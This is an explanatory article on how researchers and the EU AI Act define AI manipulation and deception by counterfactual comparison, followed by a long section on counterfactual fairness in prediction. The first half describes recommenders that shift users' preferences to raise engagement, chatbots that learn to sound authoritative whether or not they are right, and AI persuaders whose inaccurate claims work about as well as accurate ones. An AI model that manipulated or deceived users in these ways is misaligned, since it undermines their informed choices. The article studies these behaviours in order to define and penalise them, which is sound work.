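Teachers, friends and software are useful largely because they can influence people. A good teacher changes what pupils believe, and a film suggestion may give someone a taste for westerns. A definition of manipulation should therefore cover only the objectionable kinds of influence. To identify these, researchers have mostly compared what happened with what the person, or the system, would have done under other conditions.

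### Four elements

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and identifies four recurring elements, three of which require a comparison with a counterfactual world.

| Element | Meaning | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises the system's reward in training | The reward if the system's actions left the person unchanged |
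| Intent | The system acts as if it planned the change to serve its objective | What it would do if the change were certain to happen anyway |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | None |
| Harm | The change leaves the person worse off | How the person would have fared otherwise |

Covertness is still hard to measure. People may be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

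No single element is enough. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training. If we leave out intent, we count accidents as manipulation, such as when a system tries random actions during training and once does something covert and harmful. Harm is the most contentious element. Making donation the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, because people rarely change a default. This may be good for everyone, but it works by bypassing people's deliberation.

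Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulation so that they don't have to judge whether it is harmful. But that would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is useless unless it changes what pupils know. Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows about it but doesn't agree is being coerced.

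### Matching tastes or hooking users

In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender can show a user comedy, drama or addictive content. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender receives the user's preference as an input. It scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything that matches their preference or is addictive.

A policy that matches the user's preference and one that always shows addictive content both always score 1, and watch time is the same under both. The test of intent from the previous section doesn't separate them either, because under both policies the recommender intends the user to watch.

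We can tell manipulation from ordinary influence by imagining a different user. Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical person who is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches their preferences.

| Policy | Score with the original user | Score with a user who resists addictive content |
|---|---|---|
| Match the preference | 1 | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 0 |

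The addictive policy would not serve the recommender if people couldn't become addicted. We don't need to work out how the user's life would otherwise have gone to apply this test, but we do need to choose which susceptibility to imagine removing. A policy of showing comedies would also fail if people had no sense of humour, but we wouldn't call it manipulative for that reason. The test shows whether a policy relies on a particular susceptibility, and we have to judge separately whether relying on it is acceptable.

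### Preferences without the recommender

In that example the user's tastes stay the same, but real recommenders can change them. Software that maximises engagement over a long period may gain by giving people tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed comparing the preferences a user develops with those they would have developed without the system. Their method has four steps:

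1. Collect records of the items that past recommenders offered people and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to predict how each user's preferences change. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designers assume a rule that links preferences to choices, and fit the model to the choices.
3. Use the model to simulate how users would change under a new recommender.
4. Simulate the same users with a recommender that offers random items. The researchers call the resulting drift the "natural" preference shift.

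Ideally, the natural shift would be how a person's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Showing them random items is a substitute, used because the recommender then doesn't choose what they see.

The researchers measure how far a recommender has shifted users' preferences by scoring the items users chose against the preferences those users would have had otherwise. They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, if their tastes moved in certain directions. A short-term recommender maximised immediate engagement, and a long-term one maximised the total over ten steps. The penalised version gave equal weight to engagement under all three sets of preferences.

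| Recommender | Engagement under the preferences users developed | Under their initial preferences | Under their natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but by recommending items that the same users would have slightly disliked if their tastes had developed naturally. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls a slight reduction.

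The scores in the table were calculated using the true rules for how the simulated users changed. In practice, designers would have only the model they had trained to predict those changes. That model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-term recommenders correctly, but it gave the unpenalised one a score of 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. Designers who relied on it would have missed how far the recommender had shifted users' preferences. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation was rewarded, so their results don't show that real recommenders behave this way.

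The baseline is also open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues ask in their 2023 review whether "no recommender" means random items, the newest items first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. In the simulation, random items moved users' tastes in roughly the opposite direction from the other recommenders, so even a system that left tastes unchanged would have departed from the natural drift. If the tastes were political opinions, and people became more polarised without the recommender, it is hard to see why that drift should be the standard.

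### Changes that people want

Suppose someone asks a music service to help them learn to enjoy jazz. If it succeeds, their tastes will differ from how they would have developed naturally, so a penalty on such shifts would discourage the service from helping. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that we can separate welcome changes from manipulation only if we know people's preferences about their own preferences. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, while other people enjoy a film and wish they didn't.

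People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to become more conservative from reading history but not from an app repeatedly showing them frightening news. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about what a film contains.

Asking users for meaningful consent is a good reply to the natural baseline, but it still requires a causal comparison, because the system has to predict what the user would be like with and without the item. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could first change what people want to want, and then obtain their consent. Asking people afterwards has a similar weakness, because the change itself may be the only reason they approve of it. A platform that profits from attention also has a reason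 not to ask users how many hours they would like to spend on it next month.

Ashton and Franklin also hold that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. However, the 2023 review, which Ashton co-wrote, calls covertness a likely requirement for manipulation.

### Objectives that ignore a person's opinions

Designers could instead try to remove the system's incentive to change people, without deciding which changes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

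One method uses a path-specific effect, the part of a cause's influence that travels only along chosen causal routes. A recommendation can raise clicks because the user likes the item, or because the recommendation changes what the user will like later. To credit the system only for the first route, designers calculate its reward using the preferences the user would have developed under some default action.

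Suppose a news feed shows a user one article today and one tomorrow. She clicks on science articles with probability 0.5 and on angry articles with probability 0.4. But if she sees an angry article today, the probability that she clicks on another tomorrow rises to 0.9.

| Articles shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her preferences stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two science articles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
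| Two angry articles | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A feed that maximises actual clicks shows her the angry articles, while one with the path-specific objective uses the last column and shows her science.

Such a system ignores the delicate part of the world but doesn't protect it. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path and earns 1, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still in the way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

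Influence can also persist as a side effect. Suppose the newsreader already clicks on angry articles with probability 0.6. With her preferences held fixed, two angry articles now score 1.2, which is higher than the score for science. The feed therefore shows her the angry articles, and her taste for anger grows even though that growth adds nothing to the feed's score.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only if unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be roughly true of political beliefs, since people already hear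 from many sides. They add that it would be false if the articles that best fit a reader's current views would also radicalise him.

Designers also need a causal model of how tastes change. When the system makes a series of decisions, experiments alone generally cannot identify the path-specific effect. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in a simulator.

### Deception

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They find that the most widely shared definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false.

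A person can deceive someone with true statements. A man who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane can tell her about several real, recent crashes. If he thinks her flight is safe and wants her to think it is dangerous, he is deceiving her. Someone who repeats a false rumour he believes is not deceiving anyone.

Investigators could use the previous section's test of intent to check whether a system aims to cause a belief, but they would also have to show that the system represents the belief as false.

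Other definitions avoid this difficulty by leaving out intent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title (2025) draws on studies of animal signalling and describes deceptive systems as causing false beliefs that benefit the system.

The difference matters for chatbots trained on people's approval. Raters may approve of a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative, so the chatbot may learn to sound authoritative whether or not it is right. If this regularly misleads users, it could be deception under Park and colleagues' definition. Under the intent-based definition, it is deception only if the chatbot treats the answer as false and aims to make users believe it. The broader definition is easier to test, but it can group honest mistakes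 that training happened to reward with lies.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, forbids marketing or using an AI system that meets four conditions:

- *Technique*: it uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
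- *Distortion*: it has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- *Decision*: it thereby causes them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- *Harm*: this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is a but-for test, which requires that the influence cause a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If a chatbot uses a deceptive sales pitch on a man who was going to take out a loan anyway, the pitch does not meet this condition.

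The article does not define "otherwise". Suppose a chatbot hides a loan's fees and a customer signs. She might have signed even if the chatbot had been honest, because she needed the money, but without the chatbot she might never have heard of the loan. The word "thereby" ties the decision to the impairment the technique produced, so the more natural comparison is with the same conversation without the deception. This would match negligence cases, where courts consider what would have happened if only the unreasonable part of the defendant's conduct had been different.

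The role of intent is uncertain. A material distortion of behaviour can be either the objective or the effect, which suggests that a company cannot defend itself by saying it never meant to distort anyone's choices. But the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and the article does not explain whose purpose counts when software learned the technique in training.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

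Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists hidden sounds, embedded images and misdirection among the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat such techniques as inherently covert. But an explanatory recital in the Act extends the prohibition to cases where people know about a subliminal technique but cannot resist it. On this point the Act is closer to Ashton and Franklin than to the view that manipulation must be hidden.

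### What persuasion experiments can show

Randomised experiments can show whether a system changes people's opinions or decisions on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences, moved people towards or away from conspiracy theories, and persuaded them to sign petitions. It also reports four new experiments, with 18,978 conversations, comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders.

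In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
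| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

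These experiments measure influence without showing whether it was manipulative. A system that gave people 37 true claims could produce the same 13-point shift as one that gave them 37 invented ones. To tell manipulation from ordinary influence, investigators would need to check the claims and identify each system's goal.

Most of the influence also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

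An average effect reveals little about any one person. A shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. Some people may have moved the other way. Comparing a participant's two ratings doesn't show the effect on her, because she might have answered differently the second time after any conversation.

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, about 16.5 points more than after talking to a human persuader. The experiment therefore establishes that between 16.5% and 48% of opponents would change sides after talking to the AI but not after talking to a human. For any one person who changed sides after talking to the AI, the probability that a human would have failed to persuade her is between 34% and 100%.

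## When is a prediction counterfactually fair?

A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write this as

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. The symbols mean:

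- A is the protected attribute, and a is the person's actual value of it.
- X is everything else on record about the person, and x is what their record contains.
- U is the person's background factors.
- Ŷ is the prediction, and Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction the person would get if an intervention set their attribute to a′ and left their background factors alone.

The left-hand side is the prediction the person actually gets. We find the right-hand side by abduction, action and prediction, recomputing everything the attribute affects.

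A weaker rule would require only that changing everyone's attribute leaves the average prediction the same. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because a system could satisfy it while treating half of the population worse and the other half better because of their race. The two effects would cancel out in the average, as with the treatment that reverses every patient's outcome.

### Changing one column of the data

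Suppose a lender records each applicant's sex and income. Income, in thousands of dollars, follows the equation

income = 30 + 10A + U

where A is 1 for men and 0 for women. The extra 10 might come from discrimination by employers. A woman who earns 40 has a U of 10, so she would have earned 50 if she had been a man.

A simple audit changes her sex in the lender's data and leaves her income at 40. The table compares this audit with the full counterfactual for two scoring rules.

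| Scoring rule | Her actual score | Sex changed, income still 40 | Had she been a man earning 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Income, minus 10 for men | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The income rule passes the simple audit, but it is not counterfactually fair, because her sex lowered her income, which in turn lowered her score. Under the adjusted rule, the score always equals 30 + U, so that rule is counterfactually fair even though it fails the simple audit. A postcode or work history can carry the effect of an attribute in the same way as income.

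In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) use the simple version to correct existing systems. They run a system twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and average the two predictions. On three standard datasets, this reduced the gap between groups in favourable predictions by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point. They acknowledge that their test leaves out the causal part of the original definition. In the lending example, averaging would leave the income rule unchanged, but it would make the adjusted rule, which is counterfactually fair, unfair. The adjusted rule would become income minus 5, which gives the woman 35 but would have given her 45 as a man.

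Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, also object to changing only the attribute, since a loan applicant of another gender would probably have had a different income. Their method leaves out the variables that the attribute affects instead of recalculating them. In one example, a married man with a PhD and an income of 65,000 has a 60% chance of getting a loan. To check the prediction if he had been divorced, they remove his income and work experience, and the classifier still gives 60%. This avoids estimating what he would have earned, but it gives the classifier less information. An applicant with an unusually high income could get a worse prediction without it, even if marital status had no effect on his income.

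### Three ways to build a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute does not affect. They describe three ways to build such a predictor, each of which requires stronger assumptions than the one before:

1. *Use unaffected variables.* The designer keeps only the recorded facts that the attribute does not influence. This requires knowing which variables the attribute affects, but not how. Often few or none are left. If race is protected, the designer should also protect its causes, such as the mother's race, or the predictor could use those instead.
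2. *Infer background factors.* The designer assumes that something unrecorded, such as a student's knowledge, helps to determine the recorded facts. Abduction gives a range of likely values for each person, and the designer trains the predictor on values drawn from that range.
3. *Use residuals.* The designer assumes that each recorded fact is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and a remainder that does not. The predictor uses only the remainder. For the woman who earns 40, this is 40 − 30 − 0 = 10.

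Inferring background factors or calculating residuals usually requires knowing each person's protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues explain why with a car insurance example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge members of that race.

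Suppose a driver's taste for red is A + U, where A is 1 for members of one race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. Two drivers have a taste of 2. The one with A = 1 has an aggressiveness of 1, and the one with A = 0 has an aggressiveness of 2. A counterfactually fair insurer charges the second driver more, although the only recorded difference is race. In a linear model like this one, an ordinary regression on both race and taste for red produces the fair prices.

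Kusner and colleagues tested their methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's average first-year grade from earlier grades and an admission test score. They believed that race and sex affected all of these variables, which left no unaffected ones to use, so they built one predictor from an inferred level of knowledge and another from residuals. They compared these with two ordinary predictors on a held-out fifth of the data.

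| Predictor | Based on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, test score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and test score | 0.894 |
| Residuals | Parts of grades and test score not explained by race and sex | 0.918 |
| Knowledge | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The root mean squared error, which measures how far predictions typically are from the actual grades, was about 5% higher for the residual predictor and about 6% higher for the knowledge predictor than for the full one.

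To check the ordinary predictors for unfairness, the researchers assumed that the knowledge model was true and simulated students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the unaware predictor. Changing sex had little effect, because in the fitted model sex hardly affected grades or test scores. These results depend on the model, which assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every racial group and that any remaining gap in average scores is an effect of race. The experiment could not test these assumptions.

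### Which influences are acceptable?

Even a perfectly accurate prediction can be counterfactually unfair. Suppose a prejudiced employer turns down a qualified applicant because of her race, and being out of work makes her more likely to default on a loan. Her race has then raised her risk of default, so a lender who predicts that risk correctly treats her worse than if she had been of another race. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence and want lenders to predict only the part of the risk that race does not affect, so that loan decisions do not pass on the employer's prejudice.

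Other influences seem less objectionable. Kusner and colleagues adapt an example from admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women tended to apply for more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues think the resulting gap is acceptable if the applicants freely chose their courses.

They therefore give a second definition, which allows for acceptable paths. It changes the attribute but holds the variables on those paths at their actual values. If W stands for these variables and w for their values, the condition is

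P(Ŷ_{A←a, W←w}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, W←w}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

For a woman who applied to study English, this compares her chance of admission with the chance she would have had as a man applying to English. It leaves out the possibility that as a man she would have chosen engineering.

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) and Silvia Chiappa (2019) developed other versions of path-specific fairness. They measure the attribute's effect along the causal paths that someone has judged unfair, and require it to be zero or small. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) say in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* that Nabi and Shpitser's method for estimating such effects assumes a linear model.

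### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim's causal fairness analysis is a more general framework. It sorts variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators and confounders, as Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues explain in *FairPFN* (2025). Mediators are variables through which the attribute affects the outcome, such as choice of course. Confounders affect the outcome and are associated with the attribute, but the attribute does not cause them.

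The framework then splits the gap between two groups into three effects. With W for choice of course, they are, for the women at Berkeley:

- *Direct*: P(admitted_{man, W(woman)} | woman) − P(admitted_{woman} | woman). This is how much a woman's chance would rise if the university treated her as a man but she applied for the same course.
- *Indirect*: P(admitted_{woman, W(man)} | woman) − P(admitted_{woman} | woman). This is how much it would rise if she applied for the course she would have chosen as a man but the university still treated her as a woman.
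- *Spurious*: P(admitted_{woman} | man) − P(admitted_{woman} | woman). This is the gap that would remain between the male and female applicants if all of them had been women.

Suppose a university has two courses, with base admission rates of 60% and 20%. Three quarters of men apply for the less selective course, and three quarters of women apply for the more selective one. The university also takes 5 percentage points off every woman's chance of admission and 10 points off the chance of anyone from out of state. Because it recruits at women's colleges in other states, 60% of the women who apply are from out of state, compared with 20% of the men. Overall, the university admits 48% of men and 19% of women.

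| Effect | Points | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | The university marks women down |
| Indirect | 20 | Women choose the harder course |
| Spurious | 4 | More of the women come from out of state |
| Total gap | 29 | |

The original definition of counterfactual fairness covers the direct and indirect effects, which total 25 points. If choice of course is an acceptable influence, only 5 of those points count. Neither version covers the effect of home state, because a woman from Nevada would still have come from Nevada if she had been a man. The effects can be added together here because none of them changes the size of another. When they interact, the general formula has to measure one of them in the opposite direction.

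Separate effects can also cancel out in the total. In the lending example, being a man raises the adjusted score by 10 through income and lowers it by 10 directly. The rule is counterfactually fair overall, but it would fail a test that banned direct effects.

### Who decides which paths are acceptable

The calculation cannot show which causal paths are acceptable. Admission records would look the same whether women freely chose the harder course or their schools steered them away from the easier one. Unless a law or policy specifies which paths are acceptable, whoever draws the causal diagram makes that decision.

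The law settles some cases. Robertson and colleagues describe Plecko and Bareinboim's category of "business necessity", which covers variables that may carry an attribute's influence because they serve a legitimate purpose. For example, a research company may hire people with doctorates even if an applicant's sex affects their chance of having one. EU law has a similar idea, objective justification, which allows such an effect only as far as the purpose requires.

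Researchers disagree about spurious effects. According to Robertson and colleagues, Plecko and Bareinboim consider them legally admissible. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's score should still count as unfair, particularly when nobody knows all the variables on the path. This seems right for a score based on postcode in a segregated city, which would disadvantage one race whether or not race caused people to live where they do.

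### When the objective rewards unfairness

A system's goal can make unfairness unavoidable. Carey and colleagues say that a system has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the system's decision. In their example, a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She may have a response incentive on the number of graduate students in her class, because she knows that number and it affects attendance. She has no response incentive on the reviews of her latest paper, because they are irrelevant to the students' test results, or on which students will fall ill, because she cannot know that in advance.

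A causal influence diagram allows a response incentive on a variable only if three conditions hold:

1. A path of arrows leads from the variable to something the system observes.
2. A path of arrows leads from the system's decision to its utility.
3. That observation is informative about the utility, given everything else the system observes.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) proves that a system's optimal policies are all counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected attribute if and only if the system has a response incentive on that attribute.

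For example, suppose a lender rewards its software for predicting defaults accurately, and people with lower incomes default more often. If sex affects income and the software uses income data, its most accurate predictions will depend on sex. Deleting the column for sex would not remove this dependence. The lender would have to withhold income data from the software or change what it rewards.

In the car insurance example, removing race from the data makes the insurer's optimal predictions unfair. An insurer that knows a driver's race and taste for red can work out exactly how aggressive the driver is, so its most accurate prediction is also fair. Without knowing race, it has to rely on the taste for red, which race affects, so every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair.

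### Recidivism scores without a known model

To test for counterfactual fairness exactly, an auditor needs to know which variables affect which others, and usually the equations that connect them. Even perfect experiments generally cannot determine these equations. Researchers have recently tried to assess counterfactual fairness with less of this information.

Rho and colleagues calculate a range for each effect instead of a single figure. Their method has three steps:

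1. An algorithm looks for causal diagrams that are compatible with the data, and the researchers rule out those that conflict with what they know about the subject.
2. A second algorithm draws thousands of possible sets of equations and background factors that fit both the diagram and the data.
3. The researchers calculate the effect under each set and report the middle 95% of the results.

Hidden factors could take infinitely many values, but the researchers prove that a finite number is enough to represent every possibility. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. These ranges are less secure than the strict limits on harm calculated from trial data, because they leave out 5% of the results and depend on how often the algorithm draws each possibility.

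The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The method estimated the spurious effect of race at 23 to 28 points and both the direct and indirect effects at exactly zero, so COMPAS passed the test of counterfactual fairness for race. But the zeros come from the diagram, which contains no path of arrows from race to the score, so no calculation based on it could have found that race affected the score.

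The results for age depend on which measure the auditor uses. The direct effect of being over 30 lies between a 24-point fall in the chance of a high score and roughly no change. But under Kusner and colleagues' measure, being over 30 would have raised that chance by between 1 and 37 points for defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences. The measures concern different defendants and different causal paths, so both results can be correct.

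*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an audit depends on the diagram. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams, too many to check, so the researchers resample the data many times, use an algorithm to find the diagrams that best fit each sample, and repeat the audit with every diagram found. If the results vary widely, the conclusion is unreliable.

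Three types of classifier were trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending without using race as an input, then audited using only causal diagrams in which nothing affects race, age or sex. Depending on the classifier, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been black. For each classifier, this figure varied by less than five percentage points across the diagrams.

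This is very different from the zero effect that Rho and colleagues report. The two teams tested different predictors and made different assumptions about the same court records. Rho and colleagues allow for hidden common causes, so the link between race and the score can be entirely spurious. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes and that nothing affects race. Under those assumptions, any link between race and a defendant's criminal record must be an effect of race.

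A narrow range therefore shows only that the permitted diagrams agree. In a simulation by Valério and colleagues, an audit found that changing the attribute would reverse 58% of one classifier's negative predictions, with a range of 50% to 67%. When they ruled out one arrow, from the attribute to another variable, the figure fell to 0.4%, with a range of 0 to 7%. An auditor who wrongly ruled out that arrow would be confident that the classifier was fair.

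### Fair ranges of predictions

Conformal prediction gives a set of likely answers instead of a single prediction, chosen so that such sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) call a set counterfactually fair if the person would have got the same set had their protected attribute been different.

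Standard conformal prediction scores how badly each possible answer fits a person's record, and returns the set of answers that score below a cut-off. Guldogan and colleagues calculate this score for the person's actual record and for what their record would have been under every other value of the protected attribute, then combine the scores, for example by averaging them. The combined score is the same whichever value the person actually has, so the set of answers is also the same. The method does not require retraining the system.

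On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, they compared it with two alternatives. One retrains the system to make counterfactually fair predictions. The other gives each student every answer they would have got under any race.

| Method | Average width of the range | Contains the actual grade | Changes with race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.85 | 90% | Yes |
| Combined scores | 3.11 | 90% | No |
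| Retrained system | about 2.96 | 90% | No |
| All answers under any race | 3.57 | 94% | No |

Combining the scores made the ranges about 9% wider than the standard ones. Retraining gave narrower ranges but made the system's single best prediction for each student less accurate. Combining the scores keeps that prediction as accurate as before, but the prediction remains unfair, so the method helps only if people base their decisions on the range.

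The method also requires an estimate of what each student's record would have been if the student were of another race. The researchers got these estimates from a causal model they fitted to the data, so the results in the last column depend on that model being correct. When they deliberately added errors to the counterfactual records, the ranges for the same student under different races differed by about 3% to 4%, compared with 40% for the standard method.

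### Learning to remove the effect

Robertson and colleagues tried to avoid having to specify a causal model by training a neural network, FairPFN, on data from about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. From each model, they produced a dataset in which a protected attribute affected the outcomes, then deleted the arrows leading out of the attribute and recalculated the outcomes. They trained the network to predict the recalculated outcomes from the original data. To use it on a new dataset, a user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

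The researchers tested the method on 600 simulated datasets, alongside methods that had access to the true causal model. On 40% of the datasets, no other method was both fairer and more accurate. On the law school data and a set of US census records, the average effect of the protected attribute on the method's predictions was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a person's attribute altered their prediction by less than 0.05 for the law students and by up to 0.2 for people in the census. But the figures for these two real datasets rely on causal diagrams that the researchers assumed, because nobody knows the attribute's true effect.

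FairPFN handles only one protected attribute at a time, and that attribute must have two possible values and not be caused by any other variable in the data. When FairPFN removed the effect of race from the law school predictions, they became more correlated with sex. Its results varied more on datasets with fewer than 250 records.

FairPFN still relies on causal assumptions, which are built into the program that generated its simulated training data. If two causal models fit a dataset equally well but imply different fair predictions, FairPFN in effect averages over them, giving more weight to the kinds of model that were common in its training. A critic can object to a particular arrow in an auditor's causal diagram, but would find assumptions built into a data-generating program much harder to challenge.

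## How does counterfactual fairness relate to equal rates between groups, and what does it cost?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For example, if a college admits half of the men who apply, it must admit half of the women who apply. Anyone with the college's records can check this by counting, whereas testing counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that critics can dispute. If the two requirements were equivalent, auditors would not need the model.

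### The case for equivalence

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity and vice versa. A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors. If men and women have the same distribution of background factors, they have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity.

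Suppose a college admits half of the applicants of each sex. The argument from parity to counterfactual fairness treats the admission decision itself as the background factor, in a causal model where changing an applicant's sex does not change that factor. In that model, the decision depends only on something that sex does not affect, so it is counterfactually fair.

They also compared methods on the law school data from the previous section. Two simple methods aim only at parity. One finds how far a student is above or below the average for their group and gives them the same relative position in the whole population. The other uses the student's percentile within their group instead.

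| Predictor | Error | Passed a test of parity? |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.881 | No |
| Residuals | 0.908 | No |
| Matching averages and spreads | 0.919 | Yes |
| Matching percentiles | 0.921 | Yes |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.936 | Yes |

The simple methods were more accurate than the predictor based on inferred knowledge, and they kept students in the same order within each group. The residual predictor is counterfactually fair by construction but failed the parity test, because the residuals still differed between groups.

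### Equal rates, different treatment

Suppose half of all children are good at maths but not languages, and the other half are good at languages but not maths. Boys' schools examine only maths, and girls' schools examine only languages. A college admits everyone with a high mark.

| Applicant | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Good at maths | Admitted | Rejected |
| Good at languages | Rejected | Admitted |

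The college admits half of the men and half of the women, so it satisfies demographic parity. But every applicant would have got the opposite decision if they had been the other sex. If a single general ability determined marks in both kinds of school, the college's records would look the same, but nobody's decision would depend on their sex.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes the same point with scores that follow a bell curve in each group. Measuring each person's score relative to their own group's average and spread guarantees parity. Whether the result is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores a person would get as a member of each group. No experiment can measure this correlation. If a college admitted everyone who scored above their own group's average, changing each applicant's group would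 reverse none of the decisions at a correlation of 1, a third at 0.5, and half at 0.

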